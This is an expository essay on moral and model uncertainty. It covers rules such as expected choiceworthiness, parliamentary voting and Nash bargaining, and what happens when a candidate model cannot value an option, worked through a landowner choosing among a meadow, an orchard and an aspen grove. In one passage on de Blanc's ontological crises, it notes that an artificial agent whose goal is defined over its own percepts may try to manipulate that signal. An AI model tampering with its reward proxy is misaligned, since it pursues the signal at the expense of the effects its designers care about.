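# Options that some candidate models cannot evaluate: rules for compromise when a valuation is missing

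## Compromise among rival models, and the option one of them cannot value

An agent often has to choose without knowing which description of the world is correct, or which account of what is valuable. A doctor may be unable to tell which of two diseases a patient has. A government may know all the effects of a carbon tax and still not know how much weight to give the interests of future people relative to those of people alive now. In decision theory, both are cases of an agent choosing exactly one option from a set. The agent has several candidate models, which are world models or value theories that it thinks may be correct, and it gives each a credence, its probability that the model is the correct one. A model's valuation of an option is a number, or at least a place in a ranking. A compromise procedure is any rule that uses the valuations and credences to choose one option.

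A difficulty arises when one candidate model has no valuation for some option, perhaps because the model lacks the concepts to describe it. A missing valuation differs from a valuation of zero, and also from indifference, since a model that ranks two options as equal has valued both.

The best-known compromise procedures come from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, where the candidates are moral theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, date serious philosophical work on the problem to the end of the twentieth century, apart from earlier work by Catholic theologians. Much of the vocabulary comes from the book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), which uses "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option according to a given theory.

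### Why not follow the most probable model?

The simplest policy is to do whatever is best according to the candidate model with the highest credence. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory. It is easy to apply, and it does not require the agent to compare how much is at stake under different theories.

Acting on whichever theory one finds most credible runs into trouble over what counts as one theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism. If we divide utilitarianism into ten varieties that this person finds equally plausible, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite at 10%. The policy can then require an act that the person is 90% sure is impermissible, even though only the way we divide their moral outlook has changed.

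The policy also ignores stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the case of an agent with 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing. One available action would benefit one human very slightly and harm those animals massively. Both My Favourite Theory and the related policy of choosing the option most likely to be right can recommend this action.

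In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, the best choice seems to be one that no theory ranks first. Susan, a doctor, has three drugs available and is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Drug A is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does. Drug C is the reverse. Drug B is slightly wrong either way. Susan can be certain that B is wrong, but it still looks like the sensible choice because A and C each have an even chance of being extremely wrong. If that is right, a rule that always picks some theory's top option cannot be correct in general, however it selects the theory.

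Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, reply that "slightly wrong" on one theory cannot be compared with "extremely wrong" on another because the two theories share no scale. MacAskill and colleagues answer that such comparisons are often meaningful and that, where they are not, there are principled ways to put the theories on one scale. The dispute is far from settled, but Gustafsson gave up the policy in 2022 for a different reason: over a series of choices, it can recommend a course of action that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory in which the agent has any credence.

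There is also a positive argument for weighing all the candidates. The standard advice for uncertainty about ordinary facts is to weight each possible outcome by its probability, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral questions differently. Even if moral truths are necessary, it can make sense to assign them probabilities, as it does in mathematics. Whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7 is a matter of necessity, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. People also often cannot tell which sort of uncertainty they have. A woman who wonders whether chickens are persons may not know whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to settle that before deciding whether to eat chicken.

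### Three compromise procedures

The procedure closest to ordinary decision theory is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the average of its values according to the different candidates, with each candidate's credence as its weight. For an option *a* and candidate models 1 to *k*, with credences *p* and valuations *v*, the formula is

EC(*a*) = *p*₁ × *v*₁(*a*) + *p*₂ × *v*₂(*a*) + … + *p*ₖ × *v*ₖ(*a*)

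and the agent takes an option for which the total is highest. The average makes sense only if the valuations are on a common scale. It is also open to what philosophers call fanaticism: a theory on which the stakes are enormous can settle the outcome even at a tiny credence. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being.

Worries of this kind led to the parliamentary model. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed that the agent imagine an assembly where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the agent does what the assembly decides. They negotiate in the belief that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which makes even a small party worth dealing with, although the option with the most votes always wins. In Bostrom's example,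 a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism lives mostly selfishly but gives some income to research on existential risks, because the few utilitarian delegates trade away everything else to get it. He presented the model as a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. Newberry and Ord later worked it out in more detail. One advantage they claim for it is that it avoids the tendency of averaging to favour extremes. Suppose that two theories each assign 1 to their own favourite option, 0 to the other theory's favourite, and 0.45 to a third option. However credence is divided between the theories, one of the two favourites averages at least 0.5, so the third option never has the highest average. Delegates who fear losing everything might well settle on it.

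Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, keep the negotiation but drop the voting. They treat the theories as players in a bargaining problem, a situation in which all parties can gain by agreeing but disagree about which agreement to make. The model needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. A theory's gain from an option is the option's value on that theory minus the value of the disagreement point. The rule is a weighted form of John Nash's bargaining solution. It raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory, multiplies the results and selects the option, or the lottery over options, with the largest product. An option that leaves one theory with no gain scores zero, however much the others gain. The exponents also deal with the problem of the ten utilitarianisms, because splitting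 a theory into identical copies that share its credence leaves the product unchanged. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness does better overall.

### The assumption of complete valuations

Different as they are, the three procedures share a premise, which is that every candidate model has a valuation for every option.

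Expected choiceworthiness explicitly assumes that every theory can value every option. In Newberry and Ord's statement of the procedure, each theory has a function that "assigns to each option a number", and the formula includes a term for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues limit their definition to cases where the agent can determine the expected choiceworthiness of the options, and they say that they largely set aside theories with incomplete rankings, apart from a short discussion late in the book.

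In their bargaining model, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give each theory a choiceworthiness function defined over all available options, so the model requires every option to have a value under every theory. They also assume that every theory satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which they admit is "a little awkward", since some moral theories plainly do not.

Missing valuations are a problem for the parliament too, even though a delegate can vote for a familiar option without having an opinion on all the others. Before voting, delegates trade votes and form coalitions behind compromise options, and a delegate can do neither sensibly without knowing how a proposal compares with what would otherwise happen. Newberry and Ord also allow delegates to introduce new options during the negotiation. This is meant to help them find good compromises, but it also makes missing valuations more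 likely, since one delegate can propose an option in terms that another delegate's theory does not contain.

### How a difference in ontology leaves a gap

The premise is harmless for many choices, but it becomes doubtful when the candidate models differ in ontology, the set of objects, properties and distinctions a model uses to describe the world. A valuation is defined in terms of things in one ontology, and those things may be missing from another.

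De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the problem for a single artificial agent that replaces its model of the world. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state possible in its ontology. Suppose the agent has learnt classical physics and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the utility function does too. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. Atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The agent can predict better than before, but it can no longer tell how desirable a predicted state is, because its old goal may have no definite meaning in the new ontology. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

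One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own percepts, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A signal inside the agent is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc's agent gives up its old ontology, whereas an agent that compromises keeps several, each with its own credence and valuations, but the same difficulty arises. When an option involves something that one candidate's ontology does not recognise, that candidate has no valuation for it, just as de Blanc's agent had no utilities for its new ontology immediately after the change of physics. The gap remains for as long as the agent gives that candidate any credence. De Blanc mentions a similar case, an agent with a probability distribution over many ontologies.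 He hopes that a programmer could specify the utility function for one ontology and have it translated automatically into all the others before anyone turns the agent on, so that no gap is left, and he offers a translation method that he describes as ad hoc. In his closing remarks he also raises the possibility of a single model with utilities for only some of its states.

Better evidence would not necessarily remove the gaps. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study two agents who make exactly the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, if and only if two conditions hold. The first agent's variable must account for all the dependence between the different parts of the observations, and each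 part on its own must be enough to determine it. If either condition fails, the first agent may have a concept that cannot be translated into the second agent's terms, even though they agree on every prediction.

Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as an example of a variable that meets the conditions. Separate portions of the gas all have the same temperature, and given that temperature their detailed states are independent. This makes de Blanc's example look less hopeless than he suggests, since a goal stated in terms of temperature might survive even if the atoms do not. The theorem does not strictly cover his case, because classical and quantum physics make different predictions. Wentworth and Lorell also note that people, and apparently neural networks, converge on many of the same concepts in practice. Their results concern concepts and not valuations,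 but if concepts usually translate, models will probably seldom fail to value ordinary options. Missing valuations would tend to involve unusual options, for which nobody has had reason to settle how the words apply.

### The landowner's choice

A simple invented example shows the gap. A landowner must decide what to do with a field. She can keep it as a meadow (A), plant an orchard (B) or establish a grove of aspens that all grow from a single root (N). She wants to make the land as valuable as possible as a piece of nature, and she has three candidate models of that value. It is the number of individual plants in M1, the total biomass in M2, and the quality of the habitat for birds in M3. Her credences in the models are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. All valuations are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the example assumes that the scale means the same thing in each model, to set aside the problem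 of comparing theories.

| Candidate model | Credence | A: meadow | B: orchard | N: aspen grove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: number of plants | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | no value |
| M2: biomass | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| M3: bird habitat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The empty cell has a basis in botany. An aspen's roots send up new trunks, and each trunk looks like a separate tree. *Mule deer impede Pando's recovery* (Rogers and McAvoy, 2018) describes Pando, an aspen grove that covers 43 hectares and contains an estimated 47,000 genetically identical stems. It is purportedly the largest living organism on earth. Whether Pando counts as one plant or 47,000 depends on how "plant" is defined.

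Botanists keep two counts, one of genetic individuals and one of stems. For a single plot of sassafras, another tree that spreads this way, *Long‐term demography and spatial genetic structure* reports 31 genetic individuals, of which 15 had more than one stem and one had 102. M1 has only one notion of an individual plant. That notion works well enough in a meadow or an orchard if every plant there stands on its own root, but it gives no agreed answer for the grove. The grove would rank near the bottom of M1's scale if it were counted as one plant, and might rank near the top if its trunks were counted instead.

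M2 can value the grove, because a grove can be weighed without deciding how many plants it contains. *Post-glacial biogeography of trembling aspen inferred from habitat models* gives an estimate of 6,000 tonnes for Pando. M3 can also value the grove, because nesting birds need the trunks and branches, however these are connected underground.

For the first two options the landowner can work out the expected choiceworthiness directly:

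A: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.57

B: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.52

The meadow comes out ahead because of the stakes. Credence alone would give a tie, since the meadow is better than the orchard on M1, which has half the credence, and worse on M2 and M3, which share the other half. But the meadow leads by 0.3 on M1, while the orchard leads by only 0.2 on each of the other two.

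If the landowner had just these two options, she would keep the meadow. The grove, however, is better than the meadow on both of the models that can value it, and on M2 it is better by a wide margin, so she has no good reason to leave it out of consideration. When she tries to give it a total in the same way, she gets as far as

N: 0.5 × (no value) + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6

and cannot finish the sum, because the term with the largest weight has no number in it.

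## What a missing valuation is, and how it makes the whole average undefined

The landowner cannot complete her sum because M1's notion of a plant does not determine how many plants an aspen grove contains. A cell in her table could also be empty for other reasons, and the reason affects what she can sensibly put there.

### Four kinds of gap

M1's valuation is missing because M1 doesn't specify how to turn facts about the grove into a count. Even if the landowner knew the position of every trunk and root, they still wouldn't know what number to enter.

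A model can also describe an option well but have a value function that is not defined for it. Suppose M3 scores habitat from a chart with rows for grassland, orchards and woodland, and the landowner considers digging a pond. M3 can describe the depth of the water and the reeds along the edge, but the chart has no row for ponds. De Blanc's agent was in much the same position just after it changed its model of physics.

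Some theories treat two options as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, gives the example of a "person-affecting" view on which one population is better than another only if both contain exactly the same people and the first has higher average wellbeing. If the people differ, the view does not rank the populations, even though both are fully described. Such a theory can't be included in the average, because averaging requires a number for each option. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so assigning them would rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues therefore say that no choiceworthiness function can represent an incomplete ranking.

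Finally, there is moral nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad, right or wrong. If it is correct, no option has any value, so the theory's whole row in the table is empty.

These differences affect the remedy. M1 and the habitat chart are unfinished, and someone who accepts them would probably be glad to see them completed. The landowner could ask why the number of plants seemed valuable to her, and the answer might tell her whether to count trunks or genetic individuals. For the pond, she needs only a score that fits with those already in the chart, not new concepts. By contrast, the gap in nihilism is part of the view, and so is the missing ranking in the person-affecting theory. An agent who writes a number there may have good practical reasons, but the number contradicts the theory it is supposed to represent.

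Incomparability also differs from nihilism. MacAskill imagines a choice between becoming a lawyer, which would benefit others, and becoming a clarinettist, which would further one's aesthetic ideals. A theory that offers no way to weigh these considerations still implies that there is a reason for each career and therefore a reason against each. Nihilism implies that there are no reasons at all. An agent who leaves the theory about careers out of her deliberations therefore overlooks reasons she would have if it were true, but she overlooks no such reasons by leaving out nihilism.

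Philosophical work on missing terms in the average has dealt with incomparability and nihilism, but not with models that lack the concepts to describe an option. Its central argument extends easily to these models, because it depends only on a term being missing, whatever the cause. Applying the proposed remedies to them takes more care.

### Equal value and no value

Nihilism is easy to confuse with the view that all options are equally good. Jacob Ross separated the two in 2006. He calls a theory "uniform" if it gives every option the same value, whereas nihilistic theories, in a passage that MacAskill quotes, "don't assign values to any of our options". The two kinds of theory have very different effects on a compromise, even though neither gives an agent any reason to prefer one option to another.

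Suppose that the landowner, still choosing only between the meadow and the orchard, adds a uniform model on which every use of the field is worth 0.5. She becomes 99.9% sure of it, and her three original models keep their proportions within the remaining 0.1%. The totals are now

A: 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.57 = 0.50007

B: 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.52 = 0.50002

The uniform model adds the same amount to both options' scores, so the meadow still scores higher and she chooses as she would have without that model. Ross concludes that an agent can disregard a uniform theory at any credence short of certainty.

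Now let the new model be nihilism, and let her credence in it be only 0.1%:

A: 0.999 × 0.57 + 0.001 × (no value)

B: 0.999 × 0.52 + 0.001 × (no value)

Both sums are undefined, so even a slight suspicion that nihilism is true leaves her unable to rank the options. The uniform model, by contrast, did not change her choice even though she was nearly certain of it.

Assigning nihilism a zero replaces it with a different theory, because zero is a value and a theory that gives every option zero is a uniform theory. The landowner would get her ranking back, but only through that replacement. This may be harmless for nihilism, and Ross gave a separate argument, from dominance, for setting nihilism aside. It would not be harmless for M1, because a zero would mean that the grove contains as few plants as any land on the scale, which M1 does not imply.

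The nihilism Ross and MacAskill have in mind denies only facts about what is good and right. A more thorough nihilist would also deny that there are facts about how to act under moral uncertainty. MacAskill says it is "highly unclear" how an agent should take uncertainty about that view into account.

### How the gap spreads

MacAskill calls the general problem "infectious incomparability". He first published the argument in a 2013 article on the infectiousness of nihilism and developed it in the thesis a year later. In the thesis he defends averaging, in the form of maximising expected choiceworthiness, and presents infectious incomparability as a serious problem that a defender has to solve.

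A missing valuation makes the whole average undefined, even when credence in the model is low. A low credence reduces a model's influence by multiplying its values by a small number, but if the model has no value for an option, there is nothing to multiply. Suppose the landowner cuts her credence in M1 from 0.5 to 0.0001. The grove's total still contains the term 0.0001 × (no value), so she still can't compute it. If M1 instead valued the grove at −100, far off her scale, then at the same credence it would lower the total by only 0.01.

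A missing valuation makes the average undefined even if the credence attached to it is only 0.0001. Treating that term as negligible is reasonable if the value exists and lies within known limits, but the rule doesn't assume this, and for nihilism the assumption would be false. Dismissing the term because its credence is small therefore adds an assumption to the rule, which is already a first step toward repairing it.

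The infection then spreads from outcomes to options. An option seldom has just one possible outcome, so the value a model gives an option is usually itself an average, over the ways things might turn out. MacAskill points out that a single possible state of the world in which the comparison is undefined is enough to leave the whole expectation undefined. Suppose that there is already an aspen grove next to the landowner's field, and one chance in a thousand that its roots will spread and fill the meadow with trunks. M1's value for the meadow is now

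0.999 × 0.7 + 0.001 × (no value)

and the meadow no longer has a total either. If the roots could invade the orchard as well, all three options are without one. This happens even if the risk is the same whatever she does, although a risk that she cannot influence should hardly matter to her choice.

MacAskill makes the same point with a theory that has two values and no way to trade one against the other. If one option produces more of the first value and another produces more of the second, the theory treats them as incomparable. For almost any option and any pair of values, an agent should admit some chance that the option would increase one and decrease the other. On the standard understanding of the rule, that chance, together with any credence in the theory, is enough to make the option's expected choiceworthiness undefined. This holds for almost every option and for every one of us,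 which MacAskill calls "pretty terrifying". A special argument for ignoring nihilism would not solve the problem, since nihilism is only one of the theories that cause it.

In a footnote, MacAskill says that the problem is formally very similar to what John Broome called "greedy incomparability" in 2004. The word "greedy" fits here too, because even if the missing comparison concerns a very small part of what is at stake, it prevents a judgement that all the rest would have settled.

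How badly this affects the final choice depends on the wording of the rule. Tarsney (2017) notes in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that a carefully stated requirement to maximise expected choiceworthiness has no effect where the expectations are undefined. One of his formulations forbids an option only if some alternative has a higher expectation and nothing else has a higher expectation than that alternative. In the original example, without the invading roots, this excludes the orchard, because the meadow has a higher total and no option has a higher total than the meadow, since the grove has none. But the rule doesn't help the landowner choose between the meadow and the grove, and if the roots threaten every option, it excludes nothing. An agent who follows it will never get a wrong answer because of a gap, but she may hardly ever get an answer.

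### Mild and radical incomparability

In their later book, MacAskill and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the problem. A theory with mild incomparability allows some trade-offs between different values but not others. Their example, taken from Joseph Raz, is the choice between life as a clarinettist and life as a philosopher. If someone could be an outstanding clarinettist or a mediocre philosopher, the clarinet is the better choice. If the same person could be excellent at either, there may be no fact about which is better, and the two may not be equally good either. A theory with radical incomparability includes pairs of values that never allow a trade-off, however large the gain in one and however small the loss in the other. Since most important moral decisions involve trade-offs between values, such a theory ranks very few of the options that people face.

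MacAskill and colleagues find mild incomparability reasonably plausible and do not expect it to cause serious problems. They find radical incomparability implausible but think it still deserves some credence, and they show how even a small credence in it can matter. In their example, an agent is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a view on which there is no fact about how one person's wellbeing compares with another's, so one option is at least as good as another only if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. She can either save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. On utilitarianism, saving the lives is a million times as valuable as preventing the headache, compared with doing nothing. On the other view, the two acts are incomparable.

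She should clearly save the hundred lives, but the plain average does not support even this conclusion, because the 0.01% is enough to leave the comparison undefined. The book presents the case as a difficulty for one repair of the average, in which the agent considers every way of filling the gaps, and holds that a more careful treatment of the theories' scales gets the right answer.

Whether a theory is mildly or radically incomparabilist therefore makes little difference to whether the plain average is defined. A single gap in a mild theory leaves the average undefined, just as a gap in a radical one does, and with a little uncertainty about outcomes the gap can spread to options that the theory would otherwise rank. The distinction does indicate how much a repair would have to fix. Something similar seems to hold for rival ontologies. M1 is a mild case, because it can value most fields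 and has trouble only with plants that spread underground. A candidate whose concepts fitted hardly any of the agent's options would be a radical case, and a method that handled the aspen grove well might help it very little.

### Could the agent give such models no credence?

If any positive credence in a model that cannot evaluate an option makes the average undefined, the agent might assign that model zero credence. Its term would then drop out of the sum.

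Credence should follow the evidence, and the evidence does not support certainty that nihilism and incomparability are false. MacAskill observes that many intelligent philosophers defend nihilism and that it is difficult to see how it could be a logical error or a conceptual confusion. He says that the view that different people's wellbeing is incomparable is standard in classical economics. This view is also one way to understand the common complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons.

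MacAskill and colleagues give a more general argument against zero credence, in a discussion of moral theories that forbid lying whatever the consequences. Having zero credence in a claim is usually understood to mean being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind about it. But such evidence is easy to imagine. For instance, all of one's intellectual peers might come to accept the claim after long reflection. MacAskill and colleagues also object to infinitesimal credence, which is greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number, because it departs from standard probability theory and, in their view, is still overconfident about theories that serious philosophers have held.

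Tarsney is sympathetic to regularity, the principle that any claim that is neither a logical truth nor a logical falsehood should have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. He admits that this requires some credence even in the claim that torturing babies for fun is always obligatory. But that credence can be so close to zero that any reasons it generates are too weak to be worth considering. This reassurance assumes that a claim's influence shrinks along with its credence, so it doesn't apply to a model that gives an option no valuation, because the undefined term stays undefined however small the credence is.

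The case for zero credence looks stronger when a model lacks a concept. Aspen groves exist, so if M1 cannot describe one properly, it is incomplete as a description of the world. But M1 is a candidate account of what makes land valuable, and it could be right about that even though its definition of a plant is too crude for one unusual species. Its failure with the grove may be a reason to trust it somewhat less, but it is hardly a reason to be certain that the number of plants has no bearing on the value of a meadow.

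Giving M1 no credence would also affect options that M1 has no difficulty with. If the landowner drops it and raises the other credences in proportion, M2 has 0.6 and M3 has 0.4, and the totals for her two familiar options become

A: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44

B: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64

The orchard now beats the meadow, although the only thing that counted against M1 was that it had no valuation for aspens. That missing valuation would have reversed her choice between the orchard and the meadow.

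### Does one gap discredit all averaging?

Some critics of averaging argue from cases like these that if there are moral theories whose values no one can compare, the whole project of weighing theories against each other fails. Tarsney argues in a section of his dissertation that incomparability in some cases does not threaten comparability in all the others.

His main reason is that incomparability is not specific to moral uncertainty. It can arise within a single moral theory, as when someone who feels called to fight in a war of national defence would have to abandon a sick relative, and believes the two obligations are incomparable. It can also arise outside morality, as when a person furnishing a home must choose between their own taste and that of a spouse whose taste they think is poor. Even uncertainty about ordinary facts can produce it. Tarsney cites the Pasadena game, a gamble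 described by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, for which the expected values of playing and not playing appear to be incomparable. An investor who has the slightest suspicion that her choice of shares involves incomparable duties to country and family faces the same problem, yet no one concludes from such cases that investors should stop trying to maximise their expected returns.

Tarsney compares the problem with Pascal's Wager. Suppose an act has a tiny chance of leading another person to the true religion and eternal salvation, and a tiny chance of leading that person to a false religion and eternal damnation. The act's expected value is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If an agent should have some credence in almost everything, nearly every act has such chances. Tarsney infers that decision theory needs a general way to handle small probabilities of extreme or undefined value,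 and that an agent who hedges between moral theories can use that method too. MacAskill and colleagues make much the same point about theories with infinite stakes.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts averaging for ordinary risks and rejects it for moral ones. It is less satisfying as a defence of averaging itself, because it relies on a solution that no one has yet supplied. Tarsney mentions two possible solutions. Nicholas Smith has proposed that agents may ignore any possibility whose probability falls below a certain threshold. Lara Buchak's theory allows agents to give less weight than usual to very small chances of very large gains or losses. An undefined value makes the average undefined unless its weight is zero, so Smith's proposal looks more relevant here. But it has a difficulty similar to the case of the ten utilitarianisms. If the agent divides a model that cannot evaluate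 an option into enough slightly different versions, each version falls below the threshold, and she can ignore a view in which her total credence is high.

Côté (2023) makes a more pessimistic claim in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. Côté argues from impossibility results that, on reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined as a concept. Côté also claims that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty, whether or not it uses averaging, "must generate pathological results". If this is right, removing nihilism and incomparability from the list of candidates would not be enough to make the average defined, and switching to a vote or a negotiation would bring pathologies of its own. The results concern moral theories, so applying them to rival models of the world would take a further argument.

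Even if Côté is wrong and decision theorists do agree on how to treat tiny probabilities, the solution won't apply to many models that cannot value an option. Tarsney makes this point about an agent torn between utilitarianism and a Nietzschean ideal of self-perfection. Suppose she thinks it quite likely that happiness and self-perfection, if both have value, are incomparable. Then she cannot dismiss that possibility as negligible. The landowner has the same problem with the aspen grove. She gives M1 half of her credence, more than she gives either model that can value the grove, so no sensible threshold would let her ignore it.

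## Letting silent models abstain from comparisons

The landowner can keep her full credence in M1 and still avoid the undefined sum by using M1 only where it has a valuation. M1 has no valuation for the aspen grove, but it values the meadow well above the orchard, and she has no reason to discard that information. Leaving a silent model out of part of a decision is called abstention. She could leave M1 out of only the comparisons that involve the grove, or out of the whole decision, and these policies can lead to different choices.

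### Pair by pair, or altogether

To abstain pair by pair, the landowner compares the options two at a time. For each pair she uses only the models that value both options. She takes the difference between the two values on each model, multiplies it by the model's credence, and adds up the results:

Meadow over orchard: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.05

Grove over meadow: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.17

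Grove over orchard: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.07

The grove beats both other options, so she plants aspens. For the meadow and the orchard, which every model can value, the rule agrees with expected choiceworthiness, and the margin of 0.05 is the difference between her original totals of 0.57 and 0.52. Only half of her credence counts toward the grove's margins. Dividing those margins by 0.5 would double them but not change the winner of any pair.

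If she leaves M1 out of the whole decision, M2 and M3 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the meadow and the orchard score 0.44 and 0.64, just as they did when she gave M1 no credence. The grove now has a total as well:

Grove: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

The grove wins again, but the orchard now beats the meadow. This time she still gives M1 half of her credence, and the reversal comes from adding an option. As long as she has only the meadow and the orchard to choose from, M1 takes part and the meadow leads. Once she adds the grove, she loses M1's comparison of the meadow with the orchard, which has nothing to do with aspens. (Averaging each option over whichever models can value it would keep that comparison.)

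This reversal affects only second place, but a small change in the numbers makes it affect the choice itself. Suppose the nursery can supply only enough aspens for a thin grove, worth 0.5 instead of 0.9 on M2 and still 0.6 on M3. Without M1, the grove's total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than the meadow's but less than the orchard's, so the landowner plants the orchard. If nobody had mentioned the thin grove, she would have kept the meadow. Many decision theorists hold that removing a rejected option should not alter one's choice, and whole-decision abstention violates this requirement. It also lets anyone who prefers the orchard get it easily by proposing a thin grove.

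Leaving M1 out of the whole decision affects her choice in the same way as replacing it with a uniform theory. This treatment is roughly right for nihilism, but it misrepresents M1, which is far from neutral between the meadow and the orchard.

Whole-decision abstention can also leave her with no models. If the list includes one option that M2 cannot value and another that M3 cannot value, all three models drop out, even if each can value most of the options. This could realistically happen if MacAskill is right that small chances create gaps in the valuation of almost every option.

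Those small chances cause trouble for pairwise abstention too. There is one chance in a thousand that the roots of the aspens next door will take over the meadow. Because of that chance, M1 has no value for the meadow, so it drops out of the comparison with the orchard, and the orchard wins. The landowner can prevent this by applying abstention to each outcome separately. M1 is then left out only in the one case in a thousand where the roots spread, and the meadow keeps a lead of almost exactly 0.05.

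### Ross's case for ignoring nihilism

Pairwise abstention resembles an argument about nihilism in Ross's (2006) *Rejecting ethical deflationism*. Ross holds that an agent should reject nihilism for practical purposes, however probable it is. Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, quotes the main example, in which Ross has to send a trolley either left or right. He has a credence of 0.01 in a theory on which left is better and 0.99 in nihilism. His credence in the first theory gives him some reason to choose left. Nihilism gives him no reason to choose right, because it implies that neither choice has any value or disvalue. The reason to choose left is therefore "unopposed", so he should choose left.

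MacAskill draws a general principle from this, Dominance over Theories. Under this principle, an agent should choose one option over another if some theories in which she has credence rank it higher and none ranks it lower. The remaining theories may rank the two options as equal or not rank them at all, so nihilism, which ranks nothing, does not affect the choice.

Under this principle, the landowner should prefer the original grove to the meadow, because M2 and M3 both rank the grove higher and M1 does not rank the two. The principle does not settle the choice between the grove and the orchard, because M2 ranks the grove higher and M3 ranks the orchard higher. Nor does it settle the choice between the meadow and the orchard, which the models also rank differently. MacAskill notes the same limitation in Ross's setting, where the principle lets an agent ignore nihilism if she has credence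 in just one other theory, but only in a small number of cases if she has credence in several. Weighted differences are one way to extend the principle to pairs that the models rank differently.

One of the argument's premises is also weaker when the argument is applied to M1. Ross can say that nihilism gives him no reason to send the trolley right, because there are no reasons if nihilism is true. But the landowner can say only that she hasn't found a reason against the grove in M1. M1 is about the number of plants, so it would probably provide a reason for or against the grove once someone settled how to count aspens.

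### Two objections from MacAskill

MacAskill argues that Dominance over Theories is false, on grounds he first published in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013). One of his objections is that it conflicts with a more plausible principle. He imagines an agent who can bring about one of three populations. Two of them, which I will label "equal" and "prosperous", contain the same people.

The prosperous population has much higher average wellbeing but far more inequality. The third population is larger and consists of entirely different people. It has the same average wellbeing as the equal population and slightly more inequality.

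The agent has 1% credence in an egalitarian form of utilitarianism that ranks the equal population first, the larger one second and the prosperous one last. She has 99% credence in the person-affecting view, which compares populations only if they contain the same people. It ranks the prosperous population above the equal one but doesn't rank the larger one against either. The difference in value between the prosperous and equal populations is 100 times as great on the person-affecting view as on the egalitarian one. Weighted by credence, the difference is 0.99 × 100 = 99 in favor of the prosperous population and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in favor of the equal one, so she should surely prefer the prosperous population.

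Under Dominance over Theories, however, she should choose the equal population over the larger one, and the larger one over the prosperous one, because only the egalitarian theory ranks those pairs. If her choices must not form a cycle, she then cannot choose the prosperous population over the equal one, however high her credence in the person-affecting view and however much is at stake on it. MacAskill concludes that the principle conflicts with a very weak requirement that when two theories disagree about a pair, some combination of credence and stakes should be enough to decide the choice. He calls this requirement "pretty darn plausible" and gives up the dominance principle instead.

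His other objection is that the principle can produce a cycle without any help from stakes. The leader of a world government must choose between three policies:

- Policy A controls population and uses resources moderately. It leads to a billion people at wellbeing level 4 and a billion at level 2, with some environmental damage.
- Policy B controls population and preserves resources. It leads to two billion people at level 2, with no damage.
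- Policy C preserves resources without controlling population. It leads to five billion people at level 2 and five billion at level 1.

The leader divides her credence between three theories, each of which can rank only one pair. In the table, 2 marks the better policy of that pair and 1 the worse:

| Policy | T1: person-affecting | T2: environmentalist | T3: egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | 1 |
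| B | 1 | 2 | none |
| C | none | 1 | 2 |

T1 is the only theory that ranks A against B. It compares populations of the same size by average wellbeing, so A beats B. Only T2 ranks B against C. Neither policy damages the environment, and B has the higher average, so B beats C. Only T3 ranks C against A, and C beats A because it has more total wellbeing and more equality. Every policy loses to another, so the leader has no best choice.

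Weighted differences do not help. If each theory has a credence of one third, each policy wins one comparison by a third and loses another by a third. Whole-decision abstention also fails here, because every theory has a gap, so all three drop out.

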